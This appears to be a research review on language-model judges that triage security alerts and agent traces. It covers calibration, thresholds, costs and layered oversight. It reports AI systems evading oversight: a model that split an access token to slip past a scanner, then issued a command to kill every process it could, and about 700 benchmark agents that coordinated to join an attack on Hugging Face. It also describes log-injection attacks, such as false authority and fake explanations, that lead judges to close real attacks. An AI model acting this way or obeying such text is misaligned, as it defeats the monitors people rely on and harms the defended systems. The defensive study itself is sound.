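The formula doesn't change the order of the cases, so it makes no difference to a team that reads the ten highest-scored alerts each day. It matters when someone reads the score as a probability or compares it with a fixed threshold. The formula also assumes that the real mismatches and harmless cases resemble those in the test, which was not true of ModernBERT and path traversal.

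Confidence stated in words is harder to correct because the base rate behind a stated "0.9" is unknown. The safest approach is to label a sample of cases from the system where the judge will run and recalibrate on those.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Once p is reliable, the costs of the two possible errors determine when to close a case. Let M be the cost of a missed mismatch and F the cost of a false alarm. Closing a case has an expected cost of p × M, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Closing is cheaper when p × M < (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

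p < F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should raise an alarm when the corrected probability of a mismatch exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. When one case in 1,000 is a mismatch, that threshold corresponds to a balanced score of 0.99, and the judge should close every case that scores lower. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a balanced score above 0.5 is enough to justify an alarm at the same mismatch rate.

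Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tried the 10-to-1 threshold on the UNSW-NB15 network flows. They used two conventional detectors to judge malice, and fixed rules in place of human analysts. These are the results for one detector, a random forest, with a cost of 10 for each missed attack and 1 for each false alarm:

| Rule for escalating a flow | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
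|---|---|---|---|
| Original score of at least 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Original score of at least 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Recalibrated score of at least 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The last rule cut the cost by a factor of 15 with one detector and almost 6 with the other. It changed the threshold and the calibration together, so the experiment doesn't show how much recalibration contributed. The rule also escalated every flow with a recalibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55 as "uncertain", but this changed nothing because those scores were already above the threshold. The results don't compare the rule with escalating every flow, which would miss no attacks and could do well on a dataset with so many attacks.

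### Whether models act on their own confidence

A model could in principle apply such a threshold itself. Wang and colleagues tested this on general questions by letting models decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is about 0.91 when λ is 10.

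The models answered nearly every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Applying the rule outside the model, using the same stated confidence, improved the results of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores were still negative because a good rule can't fully compensate for inflated confidence, so every model would have done better by never answering. These models date from 2025 or early 2026 and the questions weren't about telemetry, but the result is a good reason to have ordinary software apply the threshold to a recalibrated score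 instead of writing "flag only if you are 90% sure" in the prompt.

### Training a judge to close alerts

Training can make a judge's decisions worse and its confidence meaningless. After one supervised pass through the simulated alerts, Canale's Qwen3-4B wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about attack types it had not seen. He then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each alert and training favored those with higher rewards.

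| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |
| Two supervised passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |

All six runs made the model close more alerts of every kind. The reward for each verdict offers a possible explanation:

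| Verdict | If the alert is a false alarm | If the alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | +1 | −1 |
| Needs review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

If the probability of an attack is p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it for review. Closing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4. By the cost formula, this threshold means that a missed attack counts as only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review. A 10-to-1 ratio would lower the threshold to 0.09.

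Canale hypothesizes that if the model learned to follow the reward, its detection of unseen attacks would drop most, because it would probably rate them least likely to be attacks. He couldn't check this directly because the model stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer.

Canale also tried raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. In one run, wrongful closures of unseen types fell from 57% to 43%, but in another they rose from 68% to 70%. The training method may have weakened this test, because it scales rewards within each group of eight answers. If a group contains only "benign" and "needs review" verdicts, the scaling cancels out the larger penalty. When he included all the attack types in training, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. The reward may therefore pull the model toward a particular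 rate of closing alerts, whether it starts above or below that rate.

The model's stated confidence was always 0.9 because every example answer in its supervised training used that number. A rule that let the model close alerts only at a confidence of 0.9 or more therefore never stopped it from closing one. Canale recommends leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, recalibrated on separate alerts, but he didn't test this.

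### JEV and generative judges on agent traces

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* compares JEV with four generative judges, which write out their reasoning, on 5,219 agent traces from four benchmarks. The judges see the user's request and rate each trace's risk from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as an alarm. The rating covers both scope and safety, so the results don't separate mismatch with the request from danger. Precision, recall and F1 are averages over the four benchmarks.

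| Judge | Valid verdicts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 95.5% | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 1.0 s | $0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.4% | 0.919 | 0.641 | 0.741 | 33.3 s | $14.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.9% | 0.516 | 0.756 | 0.610 | 8.3 s | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.8% | 0.933 | 0.494 | 0.563 | 35.9 s | $8.36 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.4% | 0.920 | 0.372 | 0.494 | 28.7 s | $4.89 |

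JEV has the best average F1 and costs about 1/76 as much as GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 did better on two of the four benchmarks. JEV's lead also depends on how common bad traces are. On MCPHunt, the largest benchmark, JEV caught 69% of the bad traces and flagged 16.6% of the good ones, while GLM-5.2 caught 31% and flagged 2.1%. If one trace in 1,000 were bad, about 4 in 1,000 of the traces JEV flagged would be bad, compared with 15 in 1,000 for GLM-5.2.

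A fairer comparison would raise JEV's threshold until both judges flagged the same share of good traces. JEV's probabilities for the five risk levels would allow this, but *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* uses only the final rating. The paper supports using JEV as a cheap first check, but it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated, so it gives no basis for treating them as actual likelihoods.

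A missing verdict can be a sign that a trace is unsafe. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe traces, GLM-5.2 failed to give a valid verdict on 82 traces, 69 of which were unsafe. A system that treated missing verdicts as "safe" would let those 69 through.

### Thresholds that drift

Conventional detectors have a similar problem with thresholds over time. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of Windows program files and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files. Over the next eleven months, the classifier still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9986, but its false-positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At the higher rate, a team expecting 10 false alarms a day would have received 62. Monthly retraining kept the rate below 0.2% in all but one month.

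There is no comparable long-term measurement for language-model judges. Kisielewicz and colleagues set a single threshold so that JEV would flag 5% of harmless requests overall, but they found large differences between websites. Of 21 sites with enough traffic to compare, JEV flagged no harmless requests on 11, but 88% on one site whose requests contained a stray pair of braces. A provider can also change a hosted model without notice. Cloudflare serves Clef without a version number, although Clef gave identical answers to 200 requests when the researchers repeated them twelve days later.

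Canale recommends monitoring how many alerts a threshold produces, because a test of ranking can miss this kind of drift. A sudden rise in alerts would reveal a surge in false alarms, but someone has to check a sample of the closed cases to find attacks that were wrongly closed.

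## Can text inside the logs change the verdict?

An attacker can sometimes change a model's verdict by putting text in a field that the monitored system records. Newer models mostly ignore instructions in this text, but they may still accept a false explanation of the attacker's activity. Nearly all the tests so far have the model decide whether activity is malicious, and none has it compare the activity with a stated intent.

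### Who writes the logs

A web server records what its visitors send, including the address they request and the user agent, a short text in which a browser identifies itself. The visitor controls both. In an injection through logged content, someone probing the server for weaknesses adds a sentence meant for any model that later reads the log, and the server stores it with the evidence of the attack. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that the attacker needs no account and no access to the logging system, because the system is meant to record such requests.

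The model receives the log, the operator's instructions and any stated intent as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model learns to respect them only through training, so they don't reliably separate the parts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), calls them "human-controlled switches in an otherwise continuous system".

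The risk from a field depends on who can write to it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) divides the fields in cloud logs into those the provider derives and those the client supplies. The table makes finer distinctions, using the fields that Pandey and Bhujang and Canale treat as open to attackers.

| Who chooses the content | Examples |
|---|---|
| Anyone who can send a request | User agent, requested address, domain name, attempted username |
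| Someone who can already run programs on the machine | A program's path and command line |
| Someone with an employee's account | Title of a code change, reason given for emergency access |
| The recording system | Time, type of event, credential used, source address |

Only the last group is reasonably safe from injected sentences. System-call records can carry them in file names and command lines. Agent traces are more exposed, because a tool's output can include any web page the agent read. A judge at ScopeJudge's fullest context level would read that output too.

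An attacker's text must also survive parsing and shortening before it reaches the model. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists fields that survive in a company's production log system, so ordinary processing doesn't remove the problem.

### Success rates by type of attack

Pandey and Bhujang tested four types of injected text:

- direct orders to disregard earlier instructions
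- false claims of authority
- imitations of the log's own structure
- orders made to look like encoded data

They tried each type on three tasks (labeling logs, summarizing them and recommending a response) with four levels of defense, for 48 conditions in all. The model was GPT-4o-mini. Each condition used 200 synthetic logs, of which 120 were malicious and contained injected text. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a malicious log benign, left out or played down the attack in a summary, or recommended taking no action.

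Direct orders never changed a label, and orders disguised as encoded data failed on every task. The other two types often worked:

| Attack and task | No defense | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, labels | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summaries | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendations | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
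| Imitated structure, labels | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure, summaries | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure, recommendations | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all four types | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The averages in the last row make the model look safer than it was, because half of the attack types they include hardly ever worked. An attacker who knew this would use the other two types, which succeeded 50.5% of the time with no defense and 23.5% with fixed output.

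With no defense, attacks succeeded more often on summaries (38%) than on labels (21%), averaged over the four types. Imitated structure succeeded on 96% of summaries, but the model almost never called the log benign outright. It usually omitted the attack or described it too mildly, so a search of the summaries for a "benign" verdict would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Pandey and Bhujang don't report how the model performed on the same logs without injected text. But the model never labeled a malicious log benign when the injected text was a direct order, so it could probably recognize these attacks, and most of the 68% is likely due to the false claims of authority. The results also don't show whether the defenses caused false alarms on the 80 harmless logs in each condition.

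These results cover one older model on synthetic logs, and such results go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings. It predicted that direct orders would change 92% of labels with no defense, but the real figure was zero.

Attacks succeeded much more often in another benchmark. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks tried to hide activity, create false alarms, leak information or take over the model's output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2% on one model. The mix of goals may explain part of the difference, since making a model produce odd output differs from making it overlook an intrusion.

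### Orders and false explanations

Canale tested newer models on alerts from his simulated company, using a prompt that told them to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. He first added plain orders to the attacks' own events, in every field an attacker could write to, and compared each verdict with the one for the same case without the orders. The orders exposed attacks more often than they hid them. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed one case because of the orders but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of them and became more suspicious of some cases.

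He then had another model play an attacker who wrote plausible false explanations, such as that the activity was authorized maintenance. The attacker received the verdict after each attempt and could try again.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
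| Closed after all attempts | 15 (56%), up to eight attempts | 4 (17%), up to four attempts |

The results after one attempt are probably the better guide to real attacks, because an outsider rarely sees the judge's verdict. Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker, because the model called the case malicious in more than 80% of attempts, and a series of strange explanations from one account would itself be a reason to investigate.

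Flash-lite closed 19 attacks with no added text and only 6 more because of the first explanation, so ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem for it than a first attempt at deception. Gemini 4's result is less certain. About 10% of verdicts in the test of plain orders changed for reasons unrelated to the injected text, so one or two of Gemini 4's four closures could be chance.

False explanations can also work on a model they weren't written for. Canale took the ones written for the two Gemini models and tried them on a version of Qwen3-4B that he had trained on alerts. With no added text, this model closed 5 of 34 attacks. When the attacker could pick the most effective explanation for each attack, the model closed 11. Keeping a judge's identity secret or switching models is therefore weak protection.

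### Why "treat the fields as data" is not enough

An instruction in the logs works only if the model obeys it, so it makes sense to tell the model not to obey text in the logs. A false explanation works if the model counts it as evidence, even though it contains no instruction.

Suppose in the backup example, an attacker's program archives the project folder and uploads it to an outside host, and its command line describes the job as an approved backup. A judge that follows the instruction perfectly still reads the command line as data about the upload, and this data is relevant because legitimate backup programs describe themselves in the same way. In terms of J(I, T), the attacker has put a false version of the intent I inside the trace T. If the judge ignored all such descriptions, it would lose the honest ones, which help it avoid false alarms.

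Supplying the genuine stated intent separately from the logs should make this attack harder. If the user asked for a program to format source code, an upload is a mismatch whatever explanation its command line contains. An attacker who can guess the intent could still write an explanation to fit it, and a vague intent, such as "nightly backup" with no host named, would make this easier. Neither Canale nor Pandey and Bhujang tested this, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

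### Cases outside the laboratory

Researchers have found the weakness in released products, including Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which answers customers' questions about their cloud systems. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an outsider's text in a log could make the assistant show the customer a phishing link or possibly misuse connected tools. The customer wouldn't see the injected text without opening the log entry's details. Google reported a fix in March 2025, less than three months after Tenable reported the problem.

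In February 2026, Eye Security found that the agent platform OpenClaw stored text from outsiders' requests word for word in logs that its agent might read when troubleshooting. In Eye Security's test, the agent noticed the injected text and raised a warning. The maintainers fixed the problem before Eye Security published its findings.

Real attackers have also written text for models to read, but the known examples are in malware files, not logs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample, apparently a prototype, that contained a plain instruction to AI analysts. The instruction failed on some of the models the researchers tested.

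A more elaborate example came a year later in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), which analyzes a program that steals passwords and browser data. The program, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea with high confidence, contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks. The messages seem designed to make a model abandon its analysis rather than persuade it that the program is harmless. SentinelLABS doesn't report whether this worked on any model. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) covers spyware with a similar aim and notes that signatures and other conventional checks still work on it.

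Attacks of this kind gain little if the surrounding system sends every refusal, error or unfinished analysis to a person or another detector.

There seems to be no public report of a real attacker changing a judge's verdict through a log entry. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attack would leave a closed alert, which analysts seldom read.

### What each defense removes and leaves

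Marking fields as untrusted adds almost no overhead and stops many false claims of authority. In tests by Pandey and Bhujang, it cut the success rate of these claims on labels from 68% to 15%. It did little against imitated structure, which still succeeded on 75% of summaries. Manivannan and Alharthi also propose limiting the length of untrusted fields and escaping special characters, so that the text can't pass for part of the log's structure. They specify this protection but have not yet built it into their prototype.

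Filters try to detect and remove injected text before the model reads the log, but general-purpose filters can fail badly on logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested them on 32 attacks placed in cloud logs. Microsoft's filter detected one and Google's detected none. Both recognized the same text outside a log, but ordinary log formatting made it look routine.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports that a specialized filter for security logs raised the share of injections caught from 25.0% to 94.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which planted telemetry led agents to compromise the systems they were managing. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked those attacks without making the agents worse at normal work.

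Filters have three weaknesses. An attacker can spread injected text over several entries. Karanjai and colleagues found that this succeeded 76.4% of the time and could evade filters that read one entry at a time. A plausible false explanation may contain nothing that looks like an injection. Removing a suspicious field can also remove evidence, because the requested address that contains the injected text may be the only record of the attack.

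Fixed output forms limit the judge to a few labels or prewritten sentences. This prevents misleading prose and phishing links, but the judge can still choose the wrong label. False claims of authority changed 33% of labels under Pandey and Bhujang's fixed form, compared with 15% when they only marked the fields. They suggest that the narrower choice pushed the model toward "benign", but they didn't test this. Similarly, Google's fix for Cloud Assist, as Tenable describes it, removed clickable links from log summaries, but this doesn't stop injected text from influencing the summary.

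Combining these methods helps, but when Karanjai and colleagues used filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks together, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. An attacker who can send thousands of requests may need only one success. Shah also cites earlier work in which researchers tested eight defenses and got past all of them by adapting their attacks to each one, so results against a fixed set of attacks are probably too optimistic.

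Withholding untrusted text from the judge is more reliable, since it removes both instructions and false explanations. SentinelLABS advises developers to be ready to do this. But it also removes evidence, which made judges approve more bad runs in Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment. Some text can be withheld with little loss, as Anthropic found when it hid the agent's messages and tool outputs from its judge. A possible compromise is to check the untrusted fields against conventional signatures and give the judge only the match results. This would still alert the judge to known attacks, but it could miss new ones.

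The most direct way to counter false explanations is to check their claims against independent records. If a command line cites an approved maintenance job, software can look up whether the job exists, who approved it, and whether it covers this machine at this time. The records have to come from a system the attacker can't write to. Canale's models received some background from independent records, but false explanations still misled the models in some cases, perhaps because the background didn't cover the claims in them.

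Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. Ordinary software could then reject any benign verdict that depends only on fields an outsider can write. This check should work well against anonymous web requests, but less well against an employee who opens a genuine maintenance ticket as cover. Because many legitimate programs have no record beyond their own description, it would also send more harmless alerts to analysts, though none of these studies measures how many.

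The last defense is to limit the harm a wrong verdict can cause. Shah's tests show how much this matters, although they used debugging agents that could run commands, not judges. When the agents were free to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the injected command in 86.2% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Telling the agents to report findings without fixing anything cut Llama's rate to 30.0% and brought the other models' rates to 2% or less. Removing an agent's ability to change anything would stop such commands even if the model followed the injected text.

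A model that notices an injection may still be affected by it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injected text in 115 of 160 trials but still ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. It ran none in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the injected text probably influenced it.

For a judge that triages alerts, the equivalent is a policy that restricts which alerts the model may close. In Canale's test, such a policy reduced the share of the remaining attacks closed because of false explanations from 56% to 30% with flash-lite and from 17% to 8% with Gemini 4. He also tried to hide seven attacks from his complete pipeline, which adds other safeguards, and hid none of them completely. In two cases, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert about the same attack stayed open because the attacker couldn't write to any of its fields. Seven cases are too few for a reliable success rate,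 but they show the value of evidence from several systems, since an attacker who can explain away one record may have no way to change the others.

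## How much should the judge be allowed to decide, and at what cost?

A judge can work as a first detector, as a filter on other detectors' alerts, as a gate that approves or blocks actions, or as an investigator after an incident. Even with the same accuracy in all four roles, its mistakes would do different kinds of harm, and it would have much less time to answer in some roles.

| Role | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Time for an answer |
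|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | An analyst reads one more alert | The attack goes unnoticed unless another detector finds it | Minutes, but the judge must keep up with every event |
| Filter on alerts | A harmless alert stays in the queue, as it would without the judge | An attack that another detector found drops out of the queue | Minutes, because only that alert waits |
| Gate before an action | Legitimate work stops | The harmful action runs, perhaps irreversibly | Seconds, because the agent waits |
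| Investigator after an incident | Analysts follow a false lead | Damage stays unrepaired and an attacker may keep access | Hours or days |

### Reading every event

In the simulated company that Canale built, conventional detectors produce 4,732 signals from 422,509 events a day, and fusion combines these into 85 alerts. This conventional part takes 1 to 11 microseconds per event, depending on the method, and costs about $0.0001 a day in computing. A language model takes 0.9 seconds (Gemini 3.1 flash-lite) to 6.1 seconds (Gemini 4) per alert and costs $0.0008 to $0.009 per call, so one call costs 8 to 90 times as much as a day of conventional detection.

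If a model read every event, 25 at a time, it would need about 16,900 calls a day. At those prices, the calls would cost between $14 and $152 a day, which a company with 200 employees could afford. At a million events a second, closer to the scale of a large cloud provider, even the cheaper model would cost about $2.8 million a day.

For a small company, false alarms would be a bigger problem than the bill. In AuditBench, GPT-5 flagged 9% of harmless 400-line chunks. At that rate, a day's events in the simulated company would produce about 95 false alarms. Some of AuditBench's chunks were difficult by design, so the true number could be lower, but it would have to be far lower to stay within a limit of ten a day. A model makes more sense as a first detector where there are few records, or where no conventional detector has the past data it needs.

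### Filtering alerts under fixed rules

Canale's models lost a third or more of the detected attacks when they could close any alert they judged harmless. He first restricted flash-lite to closing alerts for which its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had lost, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

His complete pipeline also improves the alerts that reach the model:

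1. Tuned rules and behavior baselines produce signals, and graph fusion combines them into alerts. Rare, severe signals skip the remaining steps and go straight to analysts.
2. A fixed rule sends every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more to analysts without calling the model.
3. Gemini 4 reads the other alerts. It can close one only by answering "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.
4. Analysts receive everything that the model did not close.

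Canale tested the pipeline on three simulated two-day worlds with 209 attacks. The model's task was to detect malice. The conventional part of the pipeline found 127 attacks and raised 17.8 false alarms a day. Of those attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model answered, so only 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 25, so recall stayed at 0.61.

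Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Graph fusion makes this likely, because one attack tends to raise alerts on several linked accounts and machines. Canale suggests that a real company might have to merge linked alerts into incidents to keep the queue short. If it merged them before calling the model, one wrong verdict could close all the evidence of an attack.

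Twenty-five attacks are also a small sample, so losing none of them is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. On three fresh worlds, which Canale generated after fixing the design, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks left to it. Recall there was 0.57, again with 5.8 false alarms a day. Over all six worlds, the model lost 4 of 255 detected attacks, still a far lower rate than the 12 of 39 it lost when it could close any alert.

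Better alerts probably contributed more to this than the limits on the model did. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when filtering alerts from rarity-weighted fusion and 67% when filtering alerts from tuned graph fusion, with 3.3 false alarms a day both times. Without the limits on what the model could close, the complete pipeline would have lost four more attacks and raised 2.5 fewer false alarms a day.

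The choice of model mattered too. All the rows below use the same three worlds and the same rules.

| Model at the end of the pipeline | Recall | False alarms a day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 0.607 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 0.602 | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one supervised pass | 0.535 | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass, then reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 7.5 | 4 |
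| Qwen3-4B, two supervised passes | 0.607 | 10.2 | 0 |

The confidence rule had no effect on the Qwen models, which always output a confidence of 0.9. Only the rules that keep some alerts away from the model prevented attacks from being missed, and they could not prevent the 15 misses in the first version.

The pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types Canale was looking at when he tuned the rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types he wrote later. A team that wants to catch more unfamiliar attacks should improve detection before working on the model, because the model is a filter and can't recover attacks that detection missed.

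Gemini 4's calls cost about $2 for each two-day world, or $1 a day. It removed 12 false alarms a day, which would take an analyst an hour at five minutes each, so missing an attack is a much greater concern than the price of the calls. A local model answers in 0.26 to 0.66 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for Gemini 4 in the complete pipeline, and the telemetry never leaves the company. But reserving a graphics processor for it costs about $190 for two days. At these prices, the local model would become cheaper only at around 7,800 alerts a day.

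Canale also compared analysts who review every alert with a system that automatically contains attacks based on the verdicts, for example by isolating a machine. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, after a median of 8.9 minutes, and left analysts 6 reviews a day. The analysts who reviewed every alert stopped 32, after a median of 28.7 minutes, but had 76 reviews a day. The system took 16 automatic actions a day, two of which hit harmless activity. Canale recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

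### Approving actions before they run

Each time a gate calls a model, the agent has to wait. At the speeds Canale measured, checking 50 actions one by one would add between 45 seconds and 5 minutes to a session. False alarms also accumulate. Anthropic's judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. If its errors were independent, a session of 50 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block.

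Some designs save time and money by calling a model only for cases that rules cannot settle. *Agent-Sentry* uses two layers of conventional checks before its judge. Layer 1 compares the order of calls and the source of each argument with those in earlier legitimate runs. If an email agent normally reads a message and then forwards it, a run that forwards a message and then deletes it is unusual, and an attacker may be removing traces. Layer 1 allows the proposed call, blocks it or labels it ambiguous. Layer 2 allows an ambiguous call if its sensitive values are on a list of known values and came from trusted sources. In layer 3, the judge checks the calls that are still ambiguous for mismatches with the user's request.

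On two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, *Agent-Sentry* blocked 94.3% of the injected instructions that would otherwise have succeeded, and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. On a larger benchmark that its developers built, it blocked over 96% of attacks. These figures cover the three layers together, so they don't measure the judge's accuracy on the hard cases it receives.

Like an anomaly detector, Layer 1 learns from past runs, so it may block a legitimate but unfamiliar request before the judge can compare it with what the user asked for. It also depends partly on the agent's report of where each argument came from, which a hijacked agent could get wrong. About one in 20 legitimate runs fails, which would annoy users who run an agent many times a day.

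*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a similar gate with simpler rules. A single-event rule flags a risky type of action or a suspicious pattern in its arguments. A sequence rule flags combinations, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule fires, the action waits while a model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) reads the task description, the recent trace and the reason the rule fired. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" verdicts stop the agent. Although the judge sees the stated intent, it is asked whether the action is harmful rather than whether it matches the task.

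Claude Sonnet 5.5 also wrote the rules and the judge's prompt, by studying mistakes on training runs. Each revision had to raise the score

J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (cost / original cost)

Under this formula, halving the original cost is worth as much as raising recall by five percentage points. A five-point gain in recall also exactly offsets a five-point rise in the false-positive rate. That trade is reasonable when half the runs are unsafe, as in the training data, but poor when unsafe runs are rare.

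Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. Of these runs, 81 were unsafe.

| Which actions the model reads | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Model calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Those selected by the original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Those selected by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

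The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than checking everything and flagged half as many safe runs, but it missed more unsafe ones. The full check caught ten unsafe runs that the gate missed. In five of them, no rule selected the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded only by element number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model read the decisive action but judged it too leniently.

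Two figures in the table are less reliable than they appear. The 5.9% is only 4 of 68 safe runs, and on a separate validation set the tuned gate flagged 8 of 33, or 24.2%. The 72.8% includes 14 runs in which Anthropic's safeguards refused the request to review the trace and the gate counted the refusal as a detection. Without refusals, the tuned gate would have flagged at least 55.6% of unsafe runs and the full check at least 64.2%. In one case, the word "silently" in the task triggered the refusal, and removing it prevented the refusal. Blocking on a refusal is sensible, but a detection rate that depends on refusals can change whenever the provider adjusts its safeguards.

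Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulated teams of agents. The gate flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs, using 82% fewer tokens than a full check in one scenario and 86% fewer in the other. The harmless runs contained so few sensitive actions that the rules fired only once in one scenario and never in the other. The results therefore show how many tokens a gate can save on routine work, but give little evidence about false alarms.

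A gate can also pause the agent and let the user decide whether it should continue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI used internally for tasks lasting hours or longer. When a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running, so that the scanner never saw the whole token. No single step looked clearly wrong. OpenAI paused use of the model and added a monitor that reads the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

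This makes a false alarm much less harmful, as long as users look at what happened before they click "continue". OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gives no rates. It rated all the misses as low severity. One of them was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

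### Combining the roles

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system for the company's internal agents that uses several of these roles in turn. It has four automated layers, followed by a response from people:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text
- **Layer 1:** a model-based reviewer
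- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent
- **Layer 3:** an automated investigation

A probe needs very little compute, while an investigating agent needs many model calls. The layers are presumably ordered so that those using less compute narrow down the work for those using more. The aim is for people to step in before an incident gets worse.

Running layers in sequence reduces false alarms but can increase misses. If each of three layers caught 90% of the cases that reached it and passed on only what it flagged, the three together would catch 73% of the cases. The first layer therefore needs the highest recall, even if it raises many false alarms, because later layers can remove those. Checking a random sample of the unflagged sessions would show how much the first layer misses. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

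### Investigating after an incident

An investigator has more time but may have far more to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

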